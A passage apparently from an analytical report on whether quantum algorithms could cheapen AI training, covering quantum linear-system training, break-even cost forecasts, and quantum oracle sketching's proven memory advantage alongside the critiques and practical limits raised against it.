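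The theorem changes less for quantum linear algebra than its subject suggests. It does not affect the speedup that Harrow and colleagues found, because that speedup applies to sparse, well-conditioned matrices, which are very rare among all matrices. Training data such as language and images, unlike random bits, are also full of patterns, and the theorem does not settle whether a quantum computer could exploit them. It does imply that anyone who claims an exponential saving in reads for a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether an email is spam, should be able to name the pattern in the data that makes the saving possible.

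## Quantum algorithms for training neural networks, and a forecast of when they could pay

Harrow and colleagues' solver handles a fixed set of linear equations, whereas training a neural network means adjusting billions of weights over many thousands of steps. In *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (2023; published in Nature Communications in January 2024), Liu, Liu and colleagues found a way to write a whole training run as one very large linear system and solve it with a variant of that solver. The running time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of weights, so this is one of the most direct claims that a quantum computer could make training faster.

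### Training as one linear system

Training usually works by gradient descent. The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are, and each step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss for that weight)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The slopes depend on squares and products of the weights, which a linear solver can't handle, so Liu and colleagues use Carleman linearization, which treats each of these products as an extra unknown with its own update rule.

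Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and each training step changes it to 0.9w + 0.01w². Treating w² as a second variable, v, makes this rule linear: the new w is 0.9w + 0.01v. The new v is the square of the new w, which is 0.81w² + 0.018w³ + 0.0001w⁴. Dropping the last two terms leaves 0.81v, which is also linear. Starting from w = 1, the original rule gives a weight of 0.1346 after 20 steps and the linear version gives 0.1334, an error of less than 1 per cent.

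If the factor is 1.1 instead of 0.9, the weight grows. The dropped terms grow even faster, and after 20 steps the real weight is 13.4 while the linear version gives 10.2. The method is reliable only when training is dissipative, meaning roughly that disturbances die out from step to step. This happens where the loss curves upwards like a bowl around the current weights. The Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature. Its eigenvalues are positive in bowl-like directions and negative in directions where errors grow.

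The learning rate also has to be small, because the simplest form of the linearization treats training as a smooth flow, in which w² shrinks exactly twice as fast as w. In the first example, v would therefore lose 20 per cent at each step, close to the true 19 per cent. With a learning rate five times larger, w would halve at each step, and the smooth rule would reduce v to zero in one step, when in fact a quarter of it remains.

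The list of unknowns becomes enormous. If the method keeps products of up to four weights, a network with 7 million weights has more than 2 × 10²⁷ unknowns at every step. No classical computer could write them down, but about 100 qubits have enough amplitudes for a hundred such steps. For n weights, T steps and precision ε, the quantum running time is

T × (a power of log n and 1/ε)

when training is fully dissipative. If errors grow in a few directions, the solver has to filter those out, and T becomes T². Ordinary gradient descent takes about T × n steps.

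### Which of the conditions real training meets

The linear solver's conditions still apply, and Liu and colleagues address each of Aaronson's four. Dissipation keeps the condition number to about 2T. For the other three, they rely mostly on sparsity. If nearly all the weights are zero, a computer can load the few that remain without QRAM and read them out at the end. The speedup holds only if the number of nonzero weights, r, stays constant as the network grows, so a network with 7 billion weights could keep no more of them than one with 7 million. They consider this consistent with the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task just as well on its own.

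The paper's tests kept a tenth of the weights, which is too many for a quantum speedup. The smaller test network has about 7.45 million weights, so r, the number of nonzero weights, is about 745,000. Measuring the final state gives the position of one nonzero weight at random. Seeing every position at least once takes about r × ln r measurements, or 10 million, and each measurement needs a fresh run of the whole algorithm. A single run can be at most 7.45 million times faster than ordinary training, so 10 million runs would take longer than ordinary training even if quantum gates were as fast as classical ones.

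Recovering the values of the weights costs more. Liu and colleagues' method takes time proportional to r³. If a tenth of DeepSeek-V3's 685 billion weights are nonzero, r³ is about 3 × 10³², and even if each operation cost no more than an ordinary one on an H100, the total would be about $300 trillion. A better readout method could reduce this a great deal, but not below the cost of finding the nonzero weights.

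Even if r were small and constant, a classical computer might be able to work with just those few weights and ignore the rest, as Liu and colleagues point out. Like Harrow and colleagues, they argue that a classical method that matched theirs on every equation of this type could simulate any quantum computer. But a classical method only has to solve the equations that come up in training, which may be much easier.

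The running time can also grow steeply with depth. It is proportional to the highest power of the weights in the update rule, or to the square of that power, which Liu and colleagues bound. For a network in which each layer squares its inputs, the bound is about 3,000 with ten layers and more than 10¹⁸ with sixty. A simpler approximation near the current weights avoids such high powers, but it becomes inaccurate once the weights have moved far enough.

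The algorithm also leaves out the first stage of training, in which a classical computer trains the full network. Someone then prunes the network by setting most weights to zero, and the quantum computer trains what is left. The paper says it is harder to see how quantum technology could help with the first stage. For a language model, that stage includes learning from trillions of words, and a company would have to pay for it before it could use the quantum computer.

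### What the experiments tested

Liu and colleagues used no quantum computer in their tests. They trained a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, to sort small pictures into 100 classes. They then pruned 90 per cent of its weights and continued training while tracking the Hessian's eigenvalues. Calculating the true error of the linearization would have taken far too much computing power, so they used the eigenvalues to estimate how the error would grow.

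The estimated error fell at first, then grew exponentially as the few unstable directions came to dominate. The paper therefore proposed reading out the weights every 100 steps, pruning again and reloading. Accuracy dropped after each readout, though by less as training went on. In another version, a classical computer trained the network for ten steps after each readout. This reduced the early error growth but left most weights nonzero again, so reloading them would need QRAM.

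For a larger ResNet with 103 million weights, they examined the Hessian only once, right after pruning. The curvature was mostly bowl-like, as in the smaller network, and they expect language models to behave similarly. This is reasonable evidence that training can be dissipative for a while. It doesn't show whether the solver would give useful weights, and the error estimate leaves out the eigenvalues near zero, which are by far the most common.

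Of the main conditions, a small learning rate is plausible for frontier training, and dissipation is untested at that scale. Constant sparsity looks very unlikely, because extra weights help and developers keep adding them. For similar reasons, Gundlach and colleagues are highly skeptical of exponential speedups for training, though they say such methods could replace some training if all the conditions held.

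### Predictions without a trained network

Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd (2021), in *A quantum algorithm for training wide and deep classical neural networks*, had earlier taken a different route, which avoids reading out weights altogether. When the layers of a network are extremely wide, a formula gives the answer that the trained network would produce on average, without anyone carrying out the training:

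prediction = k · K⁻¹y

Here y lists the correct labels, 1 or −1, of the n training examples. K is an n × n table of the similarity between each pair of examples, as measured by the network, and k lists the similarity between the new example and each of them. Computing K⁻¹y means solving a linear system. In a sufficiently deep network, different examples are almost unrelated by this measure, so K is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and its condition number is close to 1. Zlokapa and colleagues keep only about log n entries in each row of K and solve the system in time proportional to log n. With the other steps included, the time is proportional to a power of log n.

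The algorithms need a QRAM that already holds the data. They also need data for which preparing k and measuring the answer take few repetitions. In a test on up to 512 pictures of handwritten eights and nines, the number of repetitions grew no faster than log n. But a much simpler approximation, which drops every off-diagonal entry of K, was just as accurate on these digits as the exact formula.

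With a diagonal K, the prediction is a vote among the training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new picture. Suppose two nines have similarities of 0.5 and 0.3, and an eight has 0.6. The nines win by 0.2. A classical computer can estimate the winner of a vote among a billion examples by sampling some of them at random. It needs about as many samples as the quantum method needs final measurements, since both numbers depend on how lopsided the vote is. So with a diagonal K, the conditions that make the quantum algorithm fast also make a classical one fast.

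In a further test on zeros and ones, using a network designed for images, keeping some off-diagonal entries did improve accuracy. The quantum version may therefore still have some advantage, at least on data where those entries matter.

Gundlach and colleagues also point out that the method returns no weights that a classical computer could use. Each prediction needs a new quantum computation. A chatbot predicts each word fragment separately, so a company using this method would need a quantum computer and the stored training data for every fragment it served, which would make cheaper training of little use.

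### A forecast with three limits

Even if an algorithm's conditions hold, the hardware has to be fast and cheap enough to make it worthwhile. Gundlach and colleagues published a forecast of this in November 2025, building on a 2023 framework by Sukwoong Choi, William Moses and Neil Thompson. They ask when a given problem would satisfy three requirements:

- It exceeds the break-even size, so the quantum method costs less than the classical one.
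- The machine has enough qubits. They assume that n logical qubits can handle a problem of size 2ⁿ.
- The computation finishes within a month, or about a year for a complete training run.

They then extrapolate past trends in superconducting qubit numbers, error rates and gate speeds. All three limits change over time, and an algorithm becomes useful once some problem size falls within them.

The most important input is the slowdown of 10¹³, the product of three factors. Superconducting gates are about 10³ times slower than a GPU's arithmetic, error correction makes them another 10² times slower, and a dollar buys about 10⁸ times as much parallel processing on GPUs.

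Rental prices give the same figure. A second on IBM's 27-qubit Falcon processor cost $1.60. Gundlach and colleagues assume about 2 million operations a second, which comes to roughly 10⁴ per dollar after error correction. They then multiply by ten to allow for gates that run in parallel, giving 10⁵ quantum operations per dollar. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $2 to $4 an hour, which gives about 10¹⁸ operations per dollar.

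This comparison understates the quantum computer's disadvantage. One reliable, or logical, qubit requires about 4,000 physical qubits, and a 27-qubit processor has less than 1 per cent of that number. The comparison also counts a simple quantum gate as equal to a GPU's 16-bit addition or multiplication, although a quantum computer would need many gates to perform either operation. Prices per qubit should fall as machines grow, but the slowdown for a machine built with present technology would probably exceed 10¹³.

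### Working out the break-even sizes

If a classical method takes Nᵃ steps, a quantum method takes Nᵇ and each quantum step costs S times as much, the costs are equal when S × Nᵇ = Nᵃ, which gives

break-even size = S^(1/(a − b))

Searching an unsorted list of N items takes about N steps classically and about √N with Grover's quantum algorithm. With exponents of 1 and ½, the formula again gives a list length of 10²⁶. Searching a list that long would exceed the time limit, because a quantum computer running at 10⁵ operations a second does about 2.6 × 10¹¹ operations in a month, enough to search 7 × 10²² items. To beat GPUs on cost within the month, it would have to become about 40 times cheaper relative to them at the same speed, and even then it would win only on lists of nearly 7 × 10²² items.

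Matrix multiplication matters much more for AI because it makes up most of the work in training. Multiplying two N × N matrices in the usual way takes N³ steps. A quantum method can do it in about N²/ε steps, where ε is the precision. If each quantum step is 10¹³ times as expensive as a classical one, then ignoring precision, the two methods cost the same at N = 10¹³. The main matrices in a large language model have a dimension of about 16,000. At that size, the quantum method needs 16,000 times fewer steps but still costs about 600 million times as much.

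Nobody could run the break-even problem either, because it takes 10²⁶ quantum operations, or about 30 trillion years at 10⁵ operations a second. If the user wants results accurate to 1 per cent, the break-even dimension rises to 10¹⁵. These estimates also assume a QRAM that holds the matrices and adds no overhead.

### Clustering, attention and hyperparameter search

Gundlach and colleagues also surveyed other parts of the training process, and clustering looked the most promising. Developers use it to group similar items in a dataset so that they can remove duplicates and choose what to train on. One quantum method has a running time that barely depends on the number of items. If we treat this as a comparison of n classical steps with log n quantum steps, break-even is near the 5 × 10¹⁴ calculated earlier. Gundlach and colleagues put datasets at 10¹³ tokens and expect them to more than double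 each year for a while. At that rate, datasets would reach the break-even size in less than six years.

The simplification leaves out a lot of computing time, though. By the cited formulas, sorting n items with d features each into k clusters takes about n × d × k steps on a classical computer and k²d + k^2.5 on a quantum one. With a thousand features and a thousand clusters, the quantum computer takes fewer steps by a factor of about n/k, which is 10¹⁰ for 10¹³ items. The 10¹³-fold slowdown more than cancels that gain, and break-even is near 10¹⁶ items. The method also needs data that fall into clear clusters and a QRAM large enough to hold them. Clustering only prepares the data, so even free clustering would not reduce the cost of training.

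Attention is the operation that lets a language model relate each token to every other token in a text. For N tokens, the number of steps it takes is proportional to N². A quantum method reduces this to about N^1.5 if each token relates to only a few others. For a text of a million tokens, that saves at most a factor of 1,000, which is far too little to offset the slower speed of quantum hardware.

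Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. Grover's algorithm could search for the best combination, but the forecast puts break-even at about 10²⁴ combinations. The largest search that Gundlach and colleagues know of tried several hundred. Even with the quadratic speedup, searching 10²⁴ combinations would take about 10¹² evaluations one after another, each a complete training run inside the quantum computer. Each run would also have to give the same result every time it was repeated, because Grover's algorithm fails easily when the results are noisy.

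The survey includes one more proposal for training itself, by Jonathan Allcock and colleagues in 2019. It speeds up the sum that each neuron computes over its inputs, which number about 16,000 in a large model. But the number of operations it needs grows with the 1.5th power of the product of training steps and examples, while the classical number grows in proportion to that product. Once the product passes about 260 million, the quantum method needs more operations than the classical one, even before counting any hardware slowdown.

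### A more generous comparison

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, reached similar conclusions without forecasting prices. They compared a single chip like Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, with a hypothetical quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits, any two of which can interact directly. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers would take the quantum computer about 470 logical qubits and 200 cycles of 10 microseconds each, so it could run 21 multiplications at once and complete 10,500 a second. The A100 does about 195 trillion a second, nearly 2 × 10¹⁰ times as many.

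This is consistent with the 10¹³ slowdown per dollar. If the future machine rented for the Falcon's $1.60 a second, it would cost $5,760 an hour, nearly 2,000 times as much as renting an H100. Multiplying the two gaps gives about 4 × 10¹³.

Hoefler and colleagues then set a time limit of 10⁶ seconds, just under two weeks, and compared the quantum computer this time with a special-purpose chip the size of an A100. An algorithm evaluates some function many times, and a quadratic speedup means that X quantum evaluations replace X² classical ones. Hoefler and colleagues calculated how many multiplications each evaluation could contain if the quantum computer were to finish first within the limit. With a quadratic speedup the maximum is 0.2, so the quantum computer is too slow even if the function contains only one multiplication. A cubic speedup allows about 46,000 multiplications and a quartic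 one 2.8 million.

They concluded that useful algorithms need at least a cubic or quartic speedup. Even a quartic speedup looks insufficient for training. Evaluating the ResNet with 7.45 million weights on one picture takes at least one multiplication per weight, which already exceeds the quartic budget. A company could allow more time or buy more quantum computers, but a rival using classical hardware could also buy more than one chip.

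Hoefler and colleagues also estimate how fast a quantum computer could load data. If all 10,000 qubits only loaded data, at one bit per gate, the machine would load a billion bits a second, a ten-thousandth of the A100's rate. Loading 10¹³ tokens of 16 bits each would take about two days. That might be acceptable once, but an algorithm that had to reload the data for each of a thousand runs would take five years just to load it. Hoefler and colleagues expect quantum computers to be useful for problems with little data and a lot of computation, especially in chemistry and materials science.

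Planned hardware would also fall short of the break-even points. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) describes machines that use individual atoms as qubits. Its long-term hope is a broad practical advantage in tasks such as chemistry, cryptography and optimization, using 10⁹ to 10¹² quantum operations. Break-even takes 10¹³ operations for search, ten times the top of that range, and 10¹⁴ times the top of the range for matrix multiplication.

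### How the forecast could be wrong

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that present hardware trends will not make quantum computers important for deep learning in the next decade or two. The forecast depends heavily on superconducting machines, for which they had the most data. Trapped-ion machines make fewer errors, but their gates are about a thousand times slower. Neutral-atom machines have gates about ten times slower but cost roughly a tenth as much per second, so their cost per gate is similar.

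Photonic quantum computers, which use particles of light, might be much faster, but Gundlach and colleagues say they lack the data to assess them. If a photonic machine's error-corrected gates were as fast as a GPU's arithmetic, the first two of the slowdown's three factors would disappear, leaving the 10⁸ gap in parallel processing per dollar. Matrix multiplication would then break even at a dimension of 10⁸, which is still thousands of times too large. But an algorithm that needs log N steps instead of N would break even at about 3 billion items, well within the size of existing datasets. Fast photonic hardware would therefore be a good reason to reconsider exponential speedups, but not weaker ones.

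The model also sets every constant factor to one, because nobody knows the constants for most quantum algorithms and they tend to fall as researchers gain experience. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by multiplying the constants by factors from a thousandth to ten thousand. Matrix multiplication almost always stayed out of reach until after 2050. Neither smaller constants nor faster growth in qubit numbers changed the date for search much, because the one-month limit was the constraint.

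The forecast treats constants as unimportant for exponential speedups, which is too optimistic when the break-even size is already close to that of the largest datasets. By the formulas it cites for linear systems, the number of nonzero entries per row and the condition number slow the quantum and classical methods in about the same proportion, but only the quantum computer has to repeat the whole run for each measurement. A thousand repetitions would raise the break-even size from 5 × 10¹⁴ to about 6 × 10¹⁷, so on this point the forecast probably has quantum computers becoming useful too early.

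A model built on known running times can't assess methods whose running times are unknown. These include quantum neural networks, which use quantum circuits as layers, and algorithms not yet invented. Gundlach and colleagues take seriously the possibility that working quantum computers would lead to many new algorithms. Much of deep learning came from trying things out on real hardware, which quantum researchers can't yet do at scale. GPU progress may also stall in the 2030s, though optical or brain-inspired chips could then replace GPUs.

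A forecaster should keep some probability for a quantum training method that nobody has thought of yet. Such a method would have to offer far more than a quadratic speedup, take in little data and return a short answer, unless it avoided the limits that create these requirements. If researchers need a quantum computer to find the method, the method will arrive later than the computer. For example, someone who expects a suitable computer in 2035, and thinks it would take three years to discover and test a training algorithm on it, should put the earliest effect on AI progress at 2038.

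## Quantum oracle sketching: a proven memory saving on classical data

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues proved an exponential memory advantage that relies on quantum oracle sketching, their new way of loading data. The method builds each query from ordinary data samples as they arrive, without QRAM. It saves memory but not time, so its value depends on how much that memory would have cost.

### How samples add up to a query

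Suppose the data consist of N yes-or-no facts, one for each address x, with f(x) equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Many quantum algorithms query such data through a phase oracle, which flips the sign of the amplitude at every address where the answer is yes:

|x⟩ → (−1)^f(x) |x⟩

With QRAM, a quantum computer could do this in one lookup. In oracle sketching, it receives only a stream of random pairs (x, f(x)). Flipping a sign means rotating the amplitude's phase by π, which the computer does a little at a time. When a pair with f(x) = 1 arrives, it rotates the phase at address x by πN/M, where N is the number of addresses and M is the total number of samples. It leaves every other address alone and discards the sample. Each address comes up about M/N times, so the rotations at an address with f(x) = 1 add up to about π.

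With N = 1,000 addresses and M = 1 million samples, each address comes up about 1,000 times, give or take 32. The total angle is therefore off by about 3 per cent, or 0.1 radians. Overshoots and undershoots are about equally likely, so they largely cancel on average. The remaining error is proportional to the square of the error in the angle and is about 5N/M, or 0.005 here. To make one query with error ε, the computer therefore needs a number of samples proportional to N/ε.

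Random data can introduce errors into the computation. These errors compound when small random operations act on overlapping parts of a quantum state, and a single query can then require on the order of N² samples. In the simple case, each rotation affects only one address, so Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem. They also extend the method to vectors and sparse matrices, where the operations overlap, with nearly the same sample count.

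An algorithm usually makes several queries, and each needs fresh samples. If it makes Q queries and can tolerate a total error of ε, each query can have an error of ε/Q and so costs about NQ/ε samples. Multiplying by the number of queries gives

M ≈ N × Q² / ε

For a million addresses, ten queries and a total error of 0.1, each query takes 10⁸ samples and the whole run takes 10⁹. At an assumed millisecond per sample, the run would last 11.6 days, or about two months if the constant of about 5 from the simple case is included. The address register needs only 20 qubits.

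Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the factor Q², which arises because probabilities are the squares of amplitudes. This factor cancels any quadratic speedup. Grover's algorithm finds one marked item among a million in about a thousand queries, so sketching those queries would take at least a trillion samples. A classical computer reading the same stream would find the marked item after about a million samples, without storing any of the others.

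### What the theorems cover

The theorems cover three tasks. In the linear-systems task, random measurements of a large system, such as resistances and voltages in an electrical network, arrive one at a time, and the computer estimates one overall quantity, such as the heat that some of the components give off. In classification, labelled examples arrive and the computer predicts the label of a new one using a least-squares support vector machine, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights for the features present and takes the sign of the total. In dimension reduction, which here means principal component analysis, the computer finds where a new item lies along the leading direction.

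For a linear system with N unknowns, the quantum computer needs about N samples, up to logarithmic factors, and a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log N. With that many samples, a classical machine needs memory nearly proportional to N for large problems, because memory proportional to N^c is too little for any constant c below 1, such as 0.99. For the other two tasks, memory depends in the same way on the number of features, D.

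The data must meet conditions like the ones Aaronson listed for linear solvers. The data must be sparse and well-conditioned, and a new item must not lie too close to the boundary between the two classes. Dimension reduction also needs a reasonable first guess at the main direction.

For readout, Zhao and colleagues adapt classical shadows, a technique that uses randomised measurements of many copies of a state to produce a short classical summary of it. An ordinary computer can then use the summary to label any number of sparse new items. This improves on the wide-network algorithm of Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd, which needs a new quantum computation for every prediction.

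Each task also has a version in which the data keep changing while the underlying answer stays roughly the same. In these versions, a classical machine with too little memory needs superpolynomially more samples, meaning the number eventually outgrows every fixed power of N.

### Why the proof needs no conjecture

The lower bound on classical memory comes from an artificial task. The useful information is scattered across successive blocks of about N noisy samples, so a machine has to remember something from one block to make sense of the next. A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits across each boundary. With M samples there are about M/N boundaries, so it can bring together at most S × M/N useful bits. If a classical algorithm needs Q_C reads of the data to find the answer, then, leaving out constants,

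M × S ≥ N × Q_C

The quantum computer uses about N × Q² samples. A classical machine limited to the same number therefore needs

S ≥ Q_C / Q²

If a problem takes 10 quantum queries and 100,000 classical reads, the classical machine needs at least about 1,000 bits.

To get an exponential gap, Zhao and colleagues use a problem called Forrelation, which involves deciding whether the values of one function correlate with the Fourier transform of another. A quantum computer needs a constant number of queries, while a classical one needs nearly N. Zhao and colleagues show that this problem can be encoded as a linear system, a classification task or a dimension-reduction task. The exponential gap is consistent with the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem because hardly any random input has this correlation between the two functions.

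The argument is based on how much information a machine can carry, not how fast it computes, so the memory result would hold even if classical computers could efficiently do everything quantum ones can. The speedup from Shor's algorithm, by contrast, depends on the unproven belief that factoring is hard for classical computers. Unlimited computing time wouldn't help a small classical machine as long as the number of samples stays the same. With far more samples, it can solve the linear-systems task when the data don't change, but the best known method takes superpolynomial time.

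### Hard instances and the order of the data

The proofs of the lower bounds use specially built datasets. Zhao and colleagues reply that their quantum algorithm works on any data that meet the conditions, and that a classical algorithm that always works would have to handle the hard cases too. This is a good answer to the objection that the quantum algorithm only solves a contrived problem. But a company that sorts film reviews only needs a method that works on film reviews, and the theorem doesn't rule out a classical method that does this with little memory.

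The order of the data also matters. Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026) point out in *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams* that the classical lower bound applies to samples drawn at random within blocks that have a particular structure. It doesn't directly apply if every sample comes independently from the same large pool, or if the whole dataset arrives in shuffled order.

Shuffling has removed quantum memory advantages before, as Voronova (2026) describes in *Four Ways to Stream*. In one problem, a long list of bits arrives first, followed by questions about whether particular pairs match. With n bits, a classical machine has to store about √n of them to be ready for a question, while a quantum machine needs only about log n qubits. If the same items arrive in random order, a question turns up early, and the classical machine can wait for the two bits it concerns.

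Bouland and colleagues have proved that an exponential memory advantage can hold when data arrive in random order. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced the first sketch of the proof. Their main example is Yamakawa and Zhandry's search problem, in which the computer looks for a codeword that satisfies many random constraints. No one has proved the same for classification or dimension reduction, so the case for an exponential memory advantage on ordinary shuffled training data still rests on simulations.

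### Query algorithms that also need little memory

Oracle sketching can supply queries to any quantum algorithm, but it saves memory only if the algorithm itself needs little workspace, which a query count does not measure. For example, suppose each output of a function comes from exactly two of its 10¹² inputs, and the task is to find two inputs with the same output. One quantum algorithm uses about 10⁴ queries but stores a table of about 10⁴ entries. Another stores almost nothing but uses about 10⁶ queries. With sketching, the first algorithm loses much of the memory saving, and the second needs 10,000 times as many samples as the first, because the number of samples grows with the square of the number of queries. Whether a better compromise exists is an open question.

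Some problems provably have no good compromise between memory and the number of queries. *On the Need for (Quantum) Memory with Short Outputs* (Hao, Huang and Liu, 2026) describes a problem in which reaching the lowest possible number of queries takes exponentially large memory, even though the answer is short. *Quantum Query Advantage Requires Space* (Gao, Ji and Xie, 2026) constructs a yes-or-no function on which the quantum advantage disappears when workspace is too small. With unlimited workspace, a quantum computer needs about K queries and a classical one about K^1.05, where K measures the size of the problem. When the quantum workspace is smaller than roughly K^0.01, the quantum computer needs more queries than the classical one.

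The function is artificial, and its quantum advantage is too small to remain after sketching. The result still matters for anyone who wants to combine oracle sketching with another published algorithm, because a large saving in queries does not imply that the algorithm needs few qubits. The algorithms that Zhao and colleagues use for their three tasks make few queries, and their workspace grows only as a power of log N.

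### The simulations on film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much memory the method would save on real data. Their main examples are film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, which the algorithms sort into positive and negative, and RNA measurements from 68,000 single blood cells, which they sort by cell type. They also used a dataset of newsgroup posts and another of chemical compounds.

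The researchers ran no quantum circuits for these comparisons, even in simulation, because deep circuits on about 60 qubits are too large for classical computers to simulate. The quantum algorithm provably converges to the exact solution, so they calculated that solution on an ordinary computer and reported the solution's accuracy as the quantum machine's.

They define machine size as the largest number of memory units in use at any time. A unit is one logical qubit in a quantum computer and one stored number in a classical computer. For classification, the quantum count is

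2 × log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 4

with each logarithm rounded up. Here N is the number of items, D the number of features, and s the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column of the data table. The dataset of chemical compounds, called Dorothea, has 920 training examples with 100,000 features each. The first term is 2 × 18 = 36. Since s can't exceed 100,000, the second is at most 17, so the total is at most 57 logical qubits.

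Classical methods that keep the whole dataset must store at least every nonzero entry. Streaming methods discard each example after using it and keep only one weight per feature (100,000 for Dorothea). They can save more memory with feature hashing, which randomly merges features so that several words or genes share a weight, but this reduces accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues report that using fewer than 60 logical qubits saves about six orders of magnitude in memory over methods that store the whole dataset, including quantum ones with QRAM, and about four orders of magnitude over streaming methods at the same accuracy. The results in their appendix guarantee a smaller saving over streaming methods. For the film reviews and the blood cells, they show that a streaming method needs more than 10,000 numbers, which is at least 170 times the number of qubits. It would have to need about half a million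 numbers for the ratio to reach 10,000. On Dorothea, the saving over a streaming method with one weight per feature is about 1,750-fold.

Zhao and colleagues used general-purpose classical methods in the comparison and left methods tuned to a particular dataset, which an engineer would normally use, for later work. The best of the more elaborate streaming algorithms they tested, AWM-Sketch, keeps exact weights for the most important features. On film reviews it beat plain feature hashing by up to 6.9 percentage points at intermediate sizes, but by no more than 0.2 points at the largest.

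The savings are also much less impressive when measured in bytes. At four bytes each, Dorothea's 100,000 weights take up 400 kilobytes. Even a million times 60 units, or 60 million numbers, would take up only 240 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone.

### How many samples the saving costs

The comparisons allow every method as many samples as it needs, and Zhao and colleagues say the quantum method would probably need many more. One reason is that a small quantum computer has to rebuild its state from new data for each measurement. Voronova calls this problem consumability and proves, for a related task, that a quantum memory prepared once needs qubits in proportion to the number of questions it has to answer.

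The number of measurements depends on the margin, which is how far the new item lies from the boundary between the two classes. With the simplest readout method, it grows as one over the square of the margin. If the margin is one ten-thousandth, the computer needs about 10⁸ passes through the data. The classical streaming methods came close to their final accuracy within tens of passes. Making 10⁸ passes through Dorothea's 920 examples would take about three years at a millisecond per example.

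Zhao and colleagues say their theoretical bounds imply impractical sample counts, but they expect the bounds to be far too pessimistic, because a label can be right even when the underlying state is inaccurate. Checking this would require simulating the complete circuit, which they leave as an open problem. They tested the sketching step alone, with up to a thousand addresses and 10⁸ samples, and the number of samples it needed closely followed their formulas.

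### When classical memory would run out

The quantum computer is useful mainly when holding the data is impractical, since a classical machine that can hold it may well be faster. But the quantum computer also has to read all the data, and *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that even with this kind of memory advantage, running time still grows with the size of the input.

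This limits how much classical memory the quantum computer can replace. At a millisecond per sample, a quantum computer reads about 3 × 10¹¹ samples in ten years. Even if it needed only one sample per unknown, it could handle a linear system of at most 3 × 10¹¹ unknowns in that time. Storing one number for each takes about 1.3 terabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. With ten queries and an error of 0.1, it needs a thousand times as many samples, so the largest system is a thousand times smaller and its unknowns fit in 1.3 gigabytes.

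Zhao and colleagues suggest that parallel processing could greatly reduce the running time. Most of the operations commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, so in principle a computer could carry out many of them at once. If it processed a thousand samples at a time, the earlier run of 11.6 days would take about 17 minutes. But the rotations all act on the same few qubits, so doing them simultaneously would probably require extra qubits, which would reduce the memory saving. Nobody has published a design that shows how many extra qubits this would take.

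They also note that the quantum computer's speed matters less when the data arrive slowly. Oracle sketching is most useful for a data stream that is impractical to store or repeat. The team's post on the Quantum Frontiers blog, *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which produces petabytes of data an hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. But the quantum computer would have to keep up with the collider, which it couldn't do at a thousand samples a second.

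According to the post, 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but seeing this would take a dataset and a processing time on the same scale.

### What it would take to run

*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) examines what the method would require of a real machine. The quantum state has to stay intact for the whole stream, including any time the computer spends waiting for data. In the example with a million addresses, that is 11.6 days, which would require error correction. Each new sample also has to control a computation already in progress, whereas most current quantum computers accept a finished circuit and return the results afterwards.

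Markidis therefore built an offline version that today's systems could accept. An ordinary computer collects the samples, adds up the rotations for each address and compiles them into a circuit before the quantum computer starts. The circuit performs the same quantum operation, but the ordinary computer has to store the totals and the circuit, so the proven memory advantage no longer applies.

Markidis tested the offline version on 32 synthetic DNA sequences of 512 letters each, made by mutating four parent sequences. The task was to match each sequence with another from the same parent. The algorithm represented a sequence by how often each four-letter string occurs in it. The sequences contain 16,288 such strings in total, and 8,192 random samples were enough to find a correct match 99 per cent of the time with one query. Like Zhao's team, he calculated these results on an ordinary computer,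 assuming perfect quantum operations.

The test supports the formula for the sample count. With 32,768 samples in total, the error was about 0.001 for two queries, 0.004 for four and 0.015 for eight, so doubling the number of queries roughly quadrupled the error. The test also supports the hope that real tasks need fewer samples than the bounds imply, because the matches became reliable while the similarity scores behind them were still inaccurate.

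But the circuits were far too long for current machines. For a smaller dataset with 512 addresses, a circuit that processed 1,024 samples one by one contained about a million two-qubit gates, or roughly a thousand per sample. Even at the best present error rates, a machine would typically make an error before finishing the first sample. Combining repeated rotations at the same address cut the depth (the number of gate layers that must run in sequence) from 1.09 million to about 418,000 for one query. With eight queries the depth was still 962,000, because the computer can combine rotations only within a single query.

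By these figures, a millisecond per sample is also optimistic. At the 10⁵ logical operations a second that Gundlach and colleagues assume, a millisecond allows 100 layers of gates, but Markidis's compiled circuits need over a thousand per sample. At that rate, 10⁹ samples would take about four months. His circuits assume qubits in a line, each interacting only with its neighbours, so a better design could be much shorter. However, addressing a million items instead of 512 would make each step longer.

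### What the result changes in a forecast

This result shouldn't change a forecaster's estimate of training cost. Frontier training already reads its data as a stream, and the dataset is cheap to store. At two bytes each, 10¹³ tokens take up 20 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. The expensive memory in an AI chip holds the network's weights and intermediate results, and oracle sketching doesn't shrink those. The three tasks are also much simpler than training a neural network. According to Quantum Frontiers, the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models.

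The result should change how a forecaster treats the data-loading problem. An algorithm that makes few queries, needs little workspace and can wait for the whole dataset to stream past no longer depends on QRAM. In the earlier example, the chance that its hardware exists rises from 2 to 20 per cent. But reading the stream takes time proportional to N, so an algorithm that loads data this way can't keep an exponential speedup in total running time.

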